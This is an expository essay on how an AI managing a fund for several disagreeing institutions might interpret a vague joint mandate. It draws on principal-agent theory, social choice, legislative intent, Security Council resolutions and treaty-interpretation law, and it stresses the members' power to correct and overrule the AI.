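# How an AI Should Interpret a Vague Mandate from Institutions That Disagree

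## Mandates from several institutions, and how a rule for reading them can be judged

Governments, companies and charities often delegate a task by describing it in writing and handing over some money and authority. When several institutions do this together, they have to find wording that all of them can sign, and such wording is often loose. Diplomats, judges and the staff of international organisations have long had to work with it. An AI system that runs a budget or a programme for several institutions faces the same difficulty. The institutions have adopted one text, but each understands it differently, and the system has to decide which understanding to act on.

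### The relief fund

In a hypothetical case, a development bank, a disaster agency and a health organisation set up a relief fund of 100 million dollars and tell an AI to spend it "to protect the most vulnerable people in the region". All three adopt that wording, and none ranks above the others. The bank interprets "the most vulnerable people" as the poorest, the disaster agency as those who live in flood zones, and the health organisation as those in the worst health.

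The groups overlap. Some people are poor, ill and living on a flood plain, so they qualify under all three readings. Helping them could use 30 million, and no member has grounds to object to that spending. The other 70 million must either go to people whom at least one member would leave out or stay unspent. For example, only the disaster agency would count a healthy shopkeeper with savings and a house beside the river as vulnerable, and only the bank would count a destitute but healthy family on a dry hillside.

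### Principals, agents and mandates

A principal is a person or institution on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the agent answers. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for AI agents that work for different owners, uses nearly the same definition. The American restatement of agency law, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, also requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

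Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, political scientists who study international organisations, add a further test in *Delegation under anarchy*. They define delegation as "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent", and they hold that a principal must be able both to grant the authority and to revoke it. On their account, the US Congress's power to impeach a president does not by itself make Congress his principal. Congress is his principal on environmental regulations if it authorises him to design them and can later revoke that authority.

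Suppose it takes all three members of the relief fund to dismiss the AI. Under the stricter test, only the three together are a principal, so the bank alone is not. It is still convenient to call each member a principal, since the AI acts for each of them, and to call the group a coalition. A coalition is several principals who have jointly adopted one mandate, with none ranking above the others unless they say so. The stricter test is useful because it excludes outsiders. A provincial governor who writes to the AI every morning may influence it, but he gave it no authority and can't revoke any. Hawkins and colleagues object to looser definitions because, if affecting someone's payoffs made one a principal, nearly every strategic interaction would count as delegation.

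The mandate is the adopted text that gives the agent its goal and its powers. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, observe that states usually grant authority to an international body in its founding agreement, and that a body acting outside that authority acts *ultra vires*, beyond its powers. They distinguish grants of authority from commitments, in which a state only promises to behave in some way. The bank's promise to pay into the relief fund is a commitment, while the sentence about vulnerable people is a grant. A reading of that sentence is one definite account of what it requires or permits.

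Loose wording is not in itself a defect. Hawkins and colleagues use the word "discretion" for a grant that fixes the goal and leaves the actions open, as when a commander orders a lieutenant to "take that hill" and leaves the tactics to him. Bradley and Kelley likewise remark that precise wording may be a sign that states have delegated less. But the lieutenant knows his goal, while the AI in the relief fund answers to three institutions that signed the same mandate with different goals in mind.

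### One joint mandate or several separate ones

An agent with several principals may have a collective principal or multiple principals. Shelton (2013), in *Principal-Agent Theory and the EU*, sets out this distinction, which the political scientists Mona Lyne, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney drew in their work on international organisations. A collective principal is a group whose members together design, and hold authority over, one contract with the agent. Multiple principals each have a separate contract with the same agent. The practical test is whether each can renegotiate its terms alone. Multiple principals can, while members of a collective principal must first agree among themselves, by whatever decision rule they have. A member with a veto is still part of the collective principal, because it can block a new contract but cannot write its own.

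In late 2002 the US government wanted the United Nations weapons inspectors to report that Iraq was in material breach of earlier resolutions. But the inspectors' authority came from the Security Council, which can pass a resolution only with at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, reports that the United States, despite its power and effort, could do very little to shape what the inspectors did or wrote. Some critics concluded that the inspectors were bad agents, but Tierney argues that these critics had misunderstood where the inspectors' authority came from.

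This is one case, as Tierney himself says, and his account is not easy to reconcile with an earlier one. Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had used the same inspectors as an example of agents with wide discretion but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for specific results. Formally, one member cannot instruct the agent alone, but it is less clear how far this protects the agent from a powerful member.

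How an institution is funded can also turn a joint arrangement into separate ones. Graham's *Money and multilateralism* (2015) traces the United Nations' shift from relying mainly on mandatory contributions to relying disproportionately on restricted voluntary funds. Individual donors decide how these funds are spent, and Graham concludes that the organisation has become "increasingly bilateral". Her later essay, *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Columbia SIPA), adds that the UN's governing bodies do not directly control earmarked money.

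The same could happen to the relief fund. If the bank labelled its share "for households below the poverty line", the AI would have a clear instruction for that share. The fund would no longer be joint, and much of the interpretive problem would disappear. Shelton argues that the European Union had become a hybrid, in which a few states such as the United Kingdom and Denmark had more individual influence than a member of a collective principal would have. So an AI with a joint mandate should first check whether the shared text actually governs its work, or whether it is really working under three sets of private terms.

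### What the economics of common agency adds

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), an economics paper, models several principals who want different things from one agent and do not act together. Each offers the agent a schedule of payments that depends on the outcome. They can all see the outcome, but none can see what the agent did to bring it about. The agent cares only about the total on offer.

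Each principal can in effect cancel the others' offers and substitute a total of its own. Principal *i* wants to maximise *p · (qᵢ + zᵢ − y)*, where *p* is the probabilities of the outcomes, *qᵢ* is what each outcome is worth to principal *i*, *zᵢ* is what the other principals have offered, and *y* is the total payment schedule. A united group would maximise *p · (q − y)*, where *q* is the sum of the *qᵢ*. The separate principals settle only when none of them wants to change the total.

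The principals' combined payment is the least that would induce the action the agent takes, but that action may be the wrong one. If the agent's hidden behaviour would cause the principals a loss even when they cooperated fully, they will generally do worse by acting separately.

The model concerns payment, and nobody in the relief fund is bidding for the AI's effort, but Bernheim and Whinston also discuss when several principals count as one. They point out that stockholders may disagree about a company's objectives and yet face the manager as a single principal, because the company has procedures that guarantee a collective decision on the manager's pay. Disagreement therefore splits a principal only when its members have no procedure for reaching a collective decision. The relief fund's members had a procedure for adopting the sentence, so they count as one principal for its wording. They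 have none for deciding what "vulnerable" means, so they count as three principals on that question.

### Four sources of trouble

A mandate can be hard to follow for at least four reasons, and people tend to call all of them "vagueness".

Words are ambiguous when they have several distinct meanings. "The region" in the relief fund's mandate might be the administrative province or the whole river basin. Words are vague when a single meaning has unclear boundaries. Even if all three members agreed that "vulnerable" means poor, someone would still have to decide whether the fund serves the poorest twentieth of the population or the poorest fifth. Clauses conflict when each is clear but the agent cannot obey both. This would happen if the members added one rule that all the money must go out within ninety days and another that a field worker must visit every household before it receives anything,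 but there were too few field workers to finish the visits in time.

The wording can also hide disagreement about aims. The members want different things, and the vague wording lets them sign without settling what the money is for. Sometimes they choose it for that reason.

The usual remedies do not solve this last problem. Context often clears up an ambiguous word, and a rule of priority can settle a clash of clauses. A vague border needs a line somewhere sensible, and several places may do equally well. "Vulnerable" is also ambiguous, but its ambiguity covers a disagreement among the members. A fair test is to imagine asking them what a word means. They could probably check a map and quickly say whether "the region" means the province or the basin, but asking who the vulnerable people are would reopen the negotiation.

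### Why knowing more may not help

An unclear instruction from one person resembles a vague mandate from several institutions, but it is resolved differently. Suppose a director tells an assistant to book "somewhere quiet" for a staff retreat. The assistant can look at past bookings and the director's complaints from last year to narrow down what she probably wants. If doubt remains, the assistant asks. Her answer settles the matter, even if she only made up her mind as she gave it.

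Now give the relief fund's AI perfect knowledge of what every member wants, down to the last internal memo. It learns that the bank cares about poverty, the disaster agency about floods and the health organisation about illness. It knew that already. What it still lacks is what they agreed, and several quite different agreements fit the same wants:

- They agreed to help only the people whom all three recognise as vulnerable.
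- They agreed that each member's group should get roughly a third of the money.
- They agreed to leave the choice of group to the AI.
- They agreed on a sentence and on nothing else.

The bank's concern for the poor could be equally strong under each of these accounts, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether the bank knew of the disaster agency's reading when it signed, or whether someone proposed a definition that was rejected. If the fourth account is true, even the complete record of the talks will not contain an answer.

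What the members wanted can still be useful evidence. If the memos show that all three had residents in mind and not tourists, that point is settled. A single person can also have conflicting aims, as when the director wants a retreat that is both cheap and luxurious, but one person has the authority to settle the conflict. Qian and colleagues write that a single principal can resolve ambiguity "by fiat", whereas independent principals need mutual agreement, an arbitration policy they settled beforehand, or an arbiter they all accept. Their cases involve separate owners with separate agents, such as two engineers whose coding agents edit the same files, but the point also applies to one agent with a joint mandate. If the AI asks the bank what "vulnerable" means, it gets only the bank's answer, which the other members may not accept.

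### Six criteria for a rule

An AI in this position needs a rule for choosing what to act on. Six criteria help compare the many candidate rules.

1. Fidelity to what was adopted. The members gave authority to a text, and the AI should stay within it. Hawkins and colleagues use the word slippage for an agent that shifts policy away from what its principal wants and towards its own preferences. An AI that picked whichever reading it liked best would be doing that with a dictionary in its hand.

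2. Even-handedness among members. No member of the relief fund ranks above another, so a rule should not favour one of them merely for being that member. This does not have to mean equal money. It does count against handing the whole 100 million to the bank's reading and leaving the other two to pay for a poverty programme.

3. Resistance to manipulation. A member should not gain by misreporting its reading, or by leaning on the AI after everyone has signed. If the AI simply averages what the members tell it, the health organisation has a reason to state a more extreme position than it holds.

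4. Predictability. Members should be able to work out in advance roughly what the AI will do, and two copies of the AI that start from the same text and the same facts should reach the same result.

5. Ability to act. Floods do not wait for a drafting committee. A rule that needs unanimous approval for each payment may be scrupulously fair and still leave most of the fund in the account.

6. Openness to correction. The members, acting together, must be able to overrule the AI, amend the mandate or end it, and they must be able to do so while it still matters. This is the control that the legal definition of agency requires and the power to revoke that Hawkins and colleagues insist on. It favours an AI that announces its reading before it spends, since nobody can easily recall money from a household that has used it to rebuild a wall.

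These criteria conflict. When a payment is irreversible, acting quickly leaves less room for correction, and a rule simple enough to predict may also be easy to game. Fidelity is the awkward criterion because it assumes that the members adopted something more definite than the wording itself.

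## Whether a divided coalition has an intention to be found

Most people who receive a loose instruction try to work out what its authors meant by it. For the relief fund, that natural proposal has three steps:

1. A mandate expresses the intention of its authors.
2. The coalition is the author, so the mandate expresses the coalition's intention.
3. The agent should therefore find the coalition's intention and follow it.

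The claim that mandates express intentions is sound enough. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, illustrates it with the War Powers Resolution, a US statute under which the president must stop using the armed forces in hostilities within sixty days unless, among other things, Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941. Nobody thinks this frees a president from the deadline today, although the words alone would allow it. Readers know Congress was trying to stop presidents from fighting without its approval, and they use this to work out what it was trying to say. Similarly, nobody would read a mandate to "protect the most vulnerable people" as an order to hire bodyguards.

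The weak point is the assumption that the coalition has its own intention on the question the AI has to answer. Each of the three members certainly has one, but it is less obvious that their views combine into a single view held by the coalition.

### Three consistent members and an inconsistent majority

Suppose the AI is considering clinics in a district whose residents are poor and live on a flood plain but are healthier than most people in the region. All three members agree that the clinics are within the mandate if and only if the residents are among the "most vulnerable" and clinics would "protect" them.

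The bank thinks that the residents are among the most vulnerable and that a clinic would protect them, because they are poor and a medical bill can ruin a poor household. The disaster agency agrees that they are vulnerable, because they live on a flood plain, but a clinic would not protect them from floods. The health organisation thinks that clinics protect people, but it would not count these residents among the most vulnerable, because they are fairly healthy.

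| | Are the residents "most vulnerable"? | Would clinics "protect" them? | Are the clinics within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disaster agency | Yes | No | No |
| Health organisation | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member is consistent, the majority contradicts itself by holding that the residents are among the most vulnerable, that clinics would protect them, and that the clinics fail a test that requires only those two things. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit use it to show that a group that votes on each proposition separately can end up with contradictory views on related questions. Collins and Tan summarise their theory of group agency in *Legislative Intent and Agency*.

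Nobody in the example is lying or confused, and the AI knows exactly what each member thinks, but it still can't say whether the coalition regards the clinics as within the mandate. The answer is yes if it counts votes on each of the two conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, but no if it counts votes on the conclusion itself. Nothing in the members' opinions determines which count is right.

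The choice of which votes to count also gives members a reason to misreport their views. If the AI counts votes on the conditions, the disaster agency can block the clinics by pretending to think the residents are not especially vulnerable.

The dilemma arises only with a particular pattern of opinions. If the health organisation agreed that the residents were among the most vulnerable, two members would approve the clinics and both counts would give the same answer. So an AI can't assume in advance whether a coalition's majority views are coherent.

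### "They", not "it"

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle raised a broader doubt about legislatures in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", where he called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". Jorgensen and Shepsle's *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project* includes a mock dictionary entry that defines a legislature as "a body with no head and 535 bellies", one for each member of Congress.

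One of his arguments concerns preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose the relief fund's members vote on how to spend the disputed 70 million. The bank prefers cash grants, then flood defences, then clinics. The disaster agency prefers flood defences, then clinics, then cash. The health organisation prefers clinics, then cash, then flood defences. Cash beats flood defences, flood defences beat clinics, and clinics beat cash, each by two votes to one.

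The members could keep voting forever unless someone fixed the order of the votes, and that order would determine the winner. If they vote first between cash and flood defences, and then between the winner and clinics, clinics win. If they vote first between flood defences and clinics, and then between the winner and cash, cash wins. An AI that inferred the coalition's will from the result would mostly be learning who set the order of the votes.

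Shepsle relied here on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow listed a few conditions that one might want a method of collective choice to meet, such as that no single person dictates the outcome and that the group's ranking is not circular. He proved that, with at least two people and three options, no method can meet all of his conditions for every possible set of individual rankings.

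In *Lost in Translation*, Lupia and McCubbins object that people have made far too much of this. A method fails Arrow's test if it breaks down on a single set of rankings, even one that no real group would hold, and the theorem doesn't show how often breakdowns happen. The relief fund example supports their objection. If the health organisation preferred cash to clinics, and clinics to flood defences, cash would beat both alternatives and the circle would disappear, though the members would still disagree. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that such results can make it hard to ascribe an intention to a group, but don't make every such ascription meaningless.

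They are right about the theorem, but Shepsle also argued, without relying on it, that members can back the same measure for different reasons. In Doerfler's example, one legislator prefers a policy because she expects it to be more effective, while a colleague prefers it because he expects it to be less effective while still giving the appearance of action. Legislators also trade votes, so a unanimous vote can hide a good deal of disagreement. This argument fits the relief fund much better than the theorem does, because the fund's members had three different aims in adopting one sentence.

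### Intending to enact a text together

Richard Ekins, a legal philosopher, replies that sceptics have refuted a caricature, in which a legislature's intention is the sum of its members' private intentions. According to *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, Law & Liberty's review of his 2012 book, his alternative borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea of interlocking intentions. When two people carry a piano upstairs, each lifts partly because the other is lifting, and each adjusts his movements to the other's. They intend to move the piano together, and neither could form that intention alone.

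Ekins argues that legislators share a standing intention to consider proposals for changing the law and to treat the outcome of their procedure as binding. Even those who vote against a bill share this intention, which is why they accept defeat. The legislature then forms a particular intention based on the proposal before it. Members' private hopes for the bill are "irrelevant to the content of the joint act".

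All three members of the relief fund intended to adopt that sentence, by that procedure, as their joint instruction. The disaster agency therefore can't disown it later just because it would have preferred different words, and the fund's AI need not treat a private memo as part of the mandate.

The AI can also rely on what everyone took for granted. Ekins discusses an imaginary law, from an old debate in jurisprudence, that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. He thinks it does not cover a traveller who nods off while waiting for a train, because the legislature legislated within a legal tradition that punishes only voluntary acts. Similarly, the fund's members presumably took for granted that the AI would not bribe a customs officer to get tents across a border, though the mandate does not forbid it.

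Ekins's account doesn't settle what "vulnerable" means. If the coalition's intention is whatever the proposal contained, and the proposal was the sentence, then the AI still has only the sentence to interpret. Ekins says a proposal means what a reasonable sole legislator who paid attention to the context would be likely to intend. Collins and Tan object that this imaginary legislator seems disconnected from the actual legislature, and that Ekins leaves it unclear how the legislator is supposed to reason. The objection is strong here because a reasonable sole author could have written the fund's sentence with the poor in mind, or people on flood plains, or the sick.

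Doerfler reaches a similar conclusion through a more sceptical argument. He agrees with Ekins that adding up attitudes is the wrong way to look for a shared intention. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its members have never heard of, because they share an intention to leave legal strategy to the company's general counsel. But he argues that members of Congress have no shared intention to treat a bill's sponsors as authoritative, so they share only "the bare intention to enact text into law". He suggests pretending that a statute had a single author and asking what one would conclude about her from the text, read against information that lawmakers and the public both have.

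That pretence would rule out the bodyguards, but it wouldn't help the AI choose between the bank's reading and the disaster agency's, because the pretend author has no background that would favour either. The point about companies is more useful in practice. If the three members had agreed to leave medical spending to the health organisation's judgment, the AI could treat that organisation's reading as the coalition's own on medical questions, but they have made no such agreement.

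### Procedures that give a group a view

List and Pettit think a group can have a mind of its own despite the discursive dilemma. They recommend that a group settle a question from its views on related questions, instead of polling its members on it directly. In the clinic example, the members would vote on the two conditions and accept whatever followed. The coalition would then approve the clinics, even though two of its three members think the clinics are outside the mandate.

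Ordinary institutions work in much the same way. Collins and Tan point out that even if every member of a university holds some political view, it isn't the university's view until the university ratifies it through its procedures, perhaps by a vote in the senate or a decree from the vice-chancellor. For the same reason, a group can hold a view that few of its members share.

So the relief fund's members could have a coherent intention about the clinics by next week if they adopted a procedure for forming one. Until they do, the AI can't choose a procedure itself and claim to have discovered their intention, because its choice would determine the result, however carefully it counted. It could have got the opposite answer by reading the last column of the table.

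In the meantime, the AI can use Collins and Tan's own theory to decide where to look for an intention. They hold that a legislature has a "rational point of view", a web of commitments that its procedures have produced over time. In Australia, their main example, the web includes earlier statutes, committee reports, the explanatory memorandum that accompanies a bill and the speech in which the minister introduces it. The legislature's intention in passing a new statute depends on how the statute fits with the rest of the web, and it can differ from what any individual legislator thinks or knows.

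They add that the web has to be fairly large before an intention has definite content. A new coalition that has agreed on only one sentence has hardly any web. If the relief fund's members had also adopted a budget with 40 million for river embankments, or a scoring sheet for choosing households, the AI would have good evidence of what they were jointly committed to. The bank's internal strategy paper would not count in the same way, because it never passed through the coalition's procedure. This suggests that the AI should search jointly adopted documents first, but it may well find no answer anywhere in the file.

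### Wording that members chose because it was unclear

Sometimes the file has no answer because the members were deliberately ambiguous. They chose wording that each could accept under its own reading. Diplomats often call this constructive ambiguity, a term usually credited to Henry Kissinger.

Byers (2004) collects examples in *Agreeing to Disagree*. After the 1967 war, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242 in an English version that called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and a French version that called for withdrawal from *the* occupied territories, which sounds like all of them. Some delegates had made clear they could accept only one of the two versions. In 1975 the UN General Assembly went further and adopted two texts about Korea on the same day, under the same resolution number. One called the armistice "indispensable" to peace in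 the area, while the other said that no durable peace was possible as long as the armistice stayed as it was.

The best-known case concerns Iraq. On 8 November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation, all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441. The Council decided, as quoted in Fry's *Remaining Valid*, that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to disarm. The Council also undertook to meet at once "to consider the situation" if it received a report of non-compliance, and recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

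The United States, Britain and several allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The United States, Britain, France and Russia had all voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1441, but they disagreed about whether the Council had authorised the invasion. The American and British governments said it had, and the French and Russian governments said it had not.

The British attorney general began with Resolution 678, which authorised force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The 1991 ceasefire terms, in Resolution 687, required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. He argued that those terms suspended the authority to use force without ending it, so a material breach would revive that authority. In Resolution 1441 the Council found such a breach and offered Iraq one last chance, which it failed to take. The Council had also promised to meet again, but only to *consider* the situation,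 and it had not adopted a proposal from some members to require a further decision.

Opponents of the war replied that the 1991 ceasefire had ended the old authorisation. The ceasefire was between Iraq and the Council, so individual states could not revive a right to fight by pointing to a breach. The Council had found Iraq in material breach without stating a consequence, and it had left out "all necessary means", the phrase it traditionally uses to authorise force. When the resolution passed, representatives of every member, including the United States and Britain, had publicly confirmed that it contained no "automaticity", meaning no automatic trigger for war.

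Byers prefers the more restrictive way of reading Council resolutions, but he argues that both cases are at least plausible and that this was deliberate. Governments had spent eight weeks trying either to secure an authorisation or to prevent one, and the final text left both arguments open. He also cites press reports that in February 2003 the French ambassador in Washington, Jean-David Levitte, urged the Americans to drop their attempt at a second resolution. Levitte reportedly argued that going to war without seeking one would be legally unclear, while going to war after a failed vote would plainly be illegal, and suggested that the two countries "agree to disagree".

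The press reports concern February, three months after the vote, so they show that France was willing to use the ambiguity by then, not that it had planned it. The argument from the text is better, though Byers notes that tired negotiators also produce unclear texts by accident. He therefore says the ambiguities were almost certainly intended by the members, "or at least evident to" them. Even the weaker claim, that the ambiguities were evident, undermines the natural proposal. If the members could all see that the text supported two readings and adopted it anyway, neither reading was what they jointly meant.

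Byers thinks each government probably believed that its own reading was legally correct, and each had reasons to accept wording that left room for the other reading. Britain needed a respectable legal argument to show a sceptical public, and the United States needed Britain's support. France and Russia wanted to delay the war and, if it came anyway, to limit the damage to the general rules on the use of force. President Bush was claiming a wide right to attack before a threat became imminent, and a disputed authorisation would do less harm to those rules than an open precedent for such wars. Byers calls this use of ambiguity a "legal safety valve" that buys time.

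*Still agreeing to disagree* (Byers, 2021) updates the analysis to cover Resolution 1973 on Libya and Resolution 2249 on Syria and Iraq, and identifies five forms of constructive ambiguity in the Council's resolutions. Byers rejects some scholars' view that such ambiguity is a "design weakness". That seems right from the drafters' point of view, but it is less reassuring for whoever has to carry out the resolution.

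### Whether settling the text betrays the bargain

Suppose the relief fund's members settled on the loose phrase "the most vulnerable people" because each had proposed its own definition and the others had rejected it. If the AI then announces that the coalition meant the poor, it attributes to the coalition a definition that its members never agreed on.

The disaster agency would have good reason to feel cheated. It gave up its own definition on the understanding that nobody else's would prevail either, and the AI then gave the bank what it had failed to win in the negotiations. Members who expect this will be warier next time. According to Byers, states did become more careful after the Iraq war. In May 2003 the Council worded Resolution 1483 very tightly, which left little room to argue that it had approved the invasion after the fact.

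A serious counterargument is that the relief fund differs from the Security Council. Council members could leave their disagreement unresolved because each government could then act, or refuse to act, on its own reading, and no court had jurisdiction to settle the matter. The fund has one agent and one bank account. Its members told the AI to spend the money, and they must have known that it could not do so without deciding who qualified. On this view, they left that choice to the AI, and it would fail them by refusing to make it.

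Which side is right depends on whether the members left the question to the AI or kept it for themselves. Other facts might show which they did, even though the word "vulnerable" won't. If the mandate lets the AI write eligibility rules, choosing a definition is part of its job. If the members struck out a clause that would have given it that power, or arranged to meet in six months to define the term, the AI would pre-empt them by choosing a definition itself.

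Byers's example from trade law is an arrangement of the latter sort. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property allows members to exclude plants from patents but requires them to protect plant varieties, and it provided for a review of these terms after four years. Byers warns that such a text may favour one side in the meantime. The agreement's overall purpose is to set strong intellectual property rules, so anyone who reads the contradictory clause in light of that purpose will lean towards protection. An AI that decides what "vulnerable" means by appeal to the fund's general purpose could likewise favour one member without noticing.

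An agent can also ask whether its task requires it to decide the disputed point. The weapons inspectors in Iraq could report what they found and how far Iraq cooperated without ruling on whether the Council had authorised a war. Much of the relief fund's early work doesn't require settling its members' disagreement either. The AI can survey the region, rent warehouses, and help the people whom all three members recognise as vulnerable.

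The AI may still have to act on the disputed part, though. Suppose forecasters expect a severe flood in three weeks and the members can't meet before then. Doing nothing would not be neutral, since it would abandon the well-off shopkeeper by the river because of interpretations of the mandate that the disaster agency never accepted. The AI could pay to evacuate the whole flood plain and immediately tell all three members that it is doing so because of the emergency. It should describe this as its own decision, not as what the coalition meant.

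The AI should also choose means that leave the members free to decide later what "vulnerable" means. Hiring boats and buses costs comparatively little and ends when the water goes down, while an embankment would permanently commit much of the fund to the disaster agency's interpretation. The AI can set money aside so that the members can still fund a programme for the poor or the sick if they agree on one, and next year it should not cite the evacuation as proof that "vulnerable" means at risk of flooding. The bank may still fairly complain that some of the money went to people it would not have helped, and it can ask the other two members to join it in overruling the AI.

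## What treaty law says about reading a disputed text

International lawyers often have to interpret a text whose parties disagree about what they agreed to. They use the rules in Articles 31 to 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). These rules don't govern the relief fund, because its members are not states and its mandate is not a treaty. They are still worth trying, because an interpreter who follows them starts from the text and from what the parties shared, and can make progress even when the parties privately wanted different things.

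The International Court of Justice applied these rules in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). The International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and workers all have seats, adopted the convention in 1948 to protect the freedom to form and join trade unions and employers' organisations. The word "strike" does not appear in it, but workers' representatives held that it protected strikes. Employers' representatives had disputed this since 1989, and in 2012 the dispute stopped the committee that reviews compliance from discussing any cases. In May 2026 the judges advised, by ten votes to four, that the convention does protect the right to strike.

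### Words, context and purpose

Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty "in good faith in accordance with the ordinary meaning" of its terms, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

The Vienna Convention does not define good faith. The term roughly means reading a text honestly and not looking for a technicality that defeats it. If an AI did nothing but buy life insurance for every sick person in the region, it could hardly claim in good faith to be protecting them.

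Ordinary meaning is what the words usually mean, rather than what one party hoped they would mean. The 1948 convention gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities". The International Court of Justice took an activity to be any action in pursuit of an objective. Workers strike to press their demands, so a strike can be an activity. The convention does not mention strikes, but the judges would not infer from that alone that it excluded them.

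Context means the rest of the text, including the preamble and any annexes. It also covers side agreements that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and documents that some of them made and the others accepted. In the strike case, the judges read "activities" together with a later article, which defines a workers' organisation as one that furthers and defends workers' interests. They also checked the convention's express limits, which concern national law, the armed forces and the police, and found that none of them ruled out strikes.

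Interpreters usually look for a treaty's object and purpose in its preamble, which is difficult if the preamble states two purposes. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this clause for a hunting programme in the Antarctic, and Australia sued. The convention's preamble mentions the conservation of whales and the development of the whaling industry. Australia stressed conservation and wanted a narrow reading of the research clause, while Japan stressed exploitation. The Court held that neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading was justified. This partly answers Byers's worry that an appeal to purpose can quietly favour one party.

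Private hopes don't count under any of these headings. A party can consent only to what it can see when it signs, which is the text, the preamble and the accepted side documents. If hopes counted, a party could also improve its position later by producing a memo that supported its reading. In the whaling case the judges held that whether a state's hunt is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". They asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated scientific aims, and officials' mixed motives didn't decide the matter.

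### What the parties agree or do afterwards

An interpreter must also take into account what the parties do with a treaty after concluding it. For a coalition that disagrees, this is the most important part of Article 31, because its members can later settle what they left open. The International Law Commission, the body of legal experts that prepared the draft of the Vienna Convention, completed thirteen conclusions on the subject in 2018. The UN General Assembly annexed them to its resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), which brings them to governments' attention without making them binding.

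A subsequent agreement is one that all the parties reach, after concluding the treaty, about what it means or how to apply it. It can be informal and need not be legally binding, but the parties must share an understanding, know that they share it, and accept it. If all three members of the relief fund concluded that "people" includes seasonal workers, but none told the others, they would not have reached a subsequent agreement.

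Subsequent practice is what the parties do in applying a treaty, when that conduct establishes their agreement about its meaning. The International Law Commission cites an arbitration under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), whose parties were the United States, Canada and Mexico. The US government argued that separate actions by the three governments amounted to an agreement on what the treaty meant. The arbitrators found too little evidence of a subsequent agreement as such, but held that the same evidence showed a practice that established the parties' agreement.

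Practice carries more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has looked for a "concordant, common and consistent" series of acts. The Commission declined to make that a minimum requirement, and thinks even a single act can count if it establishes agreement.

A failed negotiation can be evidence too. In an investment case against Bulgaria, the arbitrators noted that Bulgaria and Cyprus had tried and failed to revise the dispute clauses of their investment treaty. They inferred that the two governments had not thought the existing text gave investors the wider rights the claimant wanted. Similarly, if the relief fund's members spent a year trying to agree on a poverty threshold and failed, an AI could hardly claim that the mandate had contained one all along.

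Parties can act together without interpreting their treaty, as when they merely agree to suspend it for a while or to set up a practical arrangement. This supports the earlier suggestion that an emergency evacuation should not become proof that "vulnerable" means at risk of flooding. Even a decision that everyone supports counts as an interpretation only to the extent that the parties agree in substance on what the treaty means. If the relief fund's members unanimously adopted a second vague sentence to explain the first, they would still not have agreed on what the first one means.

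Practice is also not generally recognised as a way to change a treaty. The Commission once proposed an article that would have allowed it, but governments at the Vienna conference deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. The Commission now presumes that parties who apply a treaty mean to interpret it, not change it, though it concedes that the two can be very hard to tell apart. Some cases are clear. If all three members began to approve payments for a football stadium, the AI should ask them to amend the mandate rather than interpret the needs of the most vulnerable people to include a stadium.

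Lawyers distinguish this from an authentic interpretation, which is a binding statement of meaning by the body or parties that made the text. Under NAFTA, for example, a joint body of the three governments could interpret a provision, and its interpretation bound any tribunal hearing an investor's claim. The Commission describes subsequent agreement and practice more cautiously, as authentic *means* of interpretation. They are authoritative because they come from the parties, but they are not necessarily conclusive.

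### When silence counts as acceptance

Under the 2018 conclusions, a party's silence may amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The best-known case concerns the temple of Preah Vihear, on the border between Cambodia and Thailand. France, which then ruled Cambodia, produced a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side, and claimed the temple so openly that Thailand had to react if it disagreed. Thailand did not, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice held that it had accepted the line on the map.

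The views of expert bodies that monitor treaties are treated differently. Under the UN General Assembly's text, a party's silence about such a view should not be presumed to mean acceptance. Governments receive so many reports from these bodies that few would have time to contest every paragraph they dislike.

A quarterly report from the relief fund's AI is more like an expert committee's report than the French map. If the AI mentions on page 60 that it has widened its definition of illness, and nobody writes back, it has learned very little. It has better grounds for treating silence as agreement if it asks each member one specific question, explains what it will do if nobody objects, and leaves time for an answer. Even then it should use the method sparingly, since an AI can write notices much faster than three offices can read them.

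### What a majority can and cannot do

In the whaling case, Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, in which every party to the whaling convention has a seat. One resolution recommended that governments permit killing whales for research only in exceptional circumstances, where the questions were critically important and other methods could not answer them. Australia argued that the resolutions were subsequent agreements, or subsequent practice, on the meaning of the research clause.

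The International Court of Justice disagreed. The Whaling Commission had adopted many of the resolutions without the support of all the parties, including Japan, so those resolutions could not establish that the parties agreed. Resolutions that everyone supported could be relevant, but the ones Australia cited only called on governments to take into account whether non-lethal methods were feasible. They did not forbid lethal methods when non-lethal ones would work.

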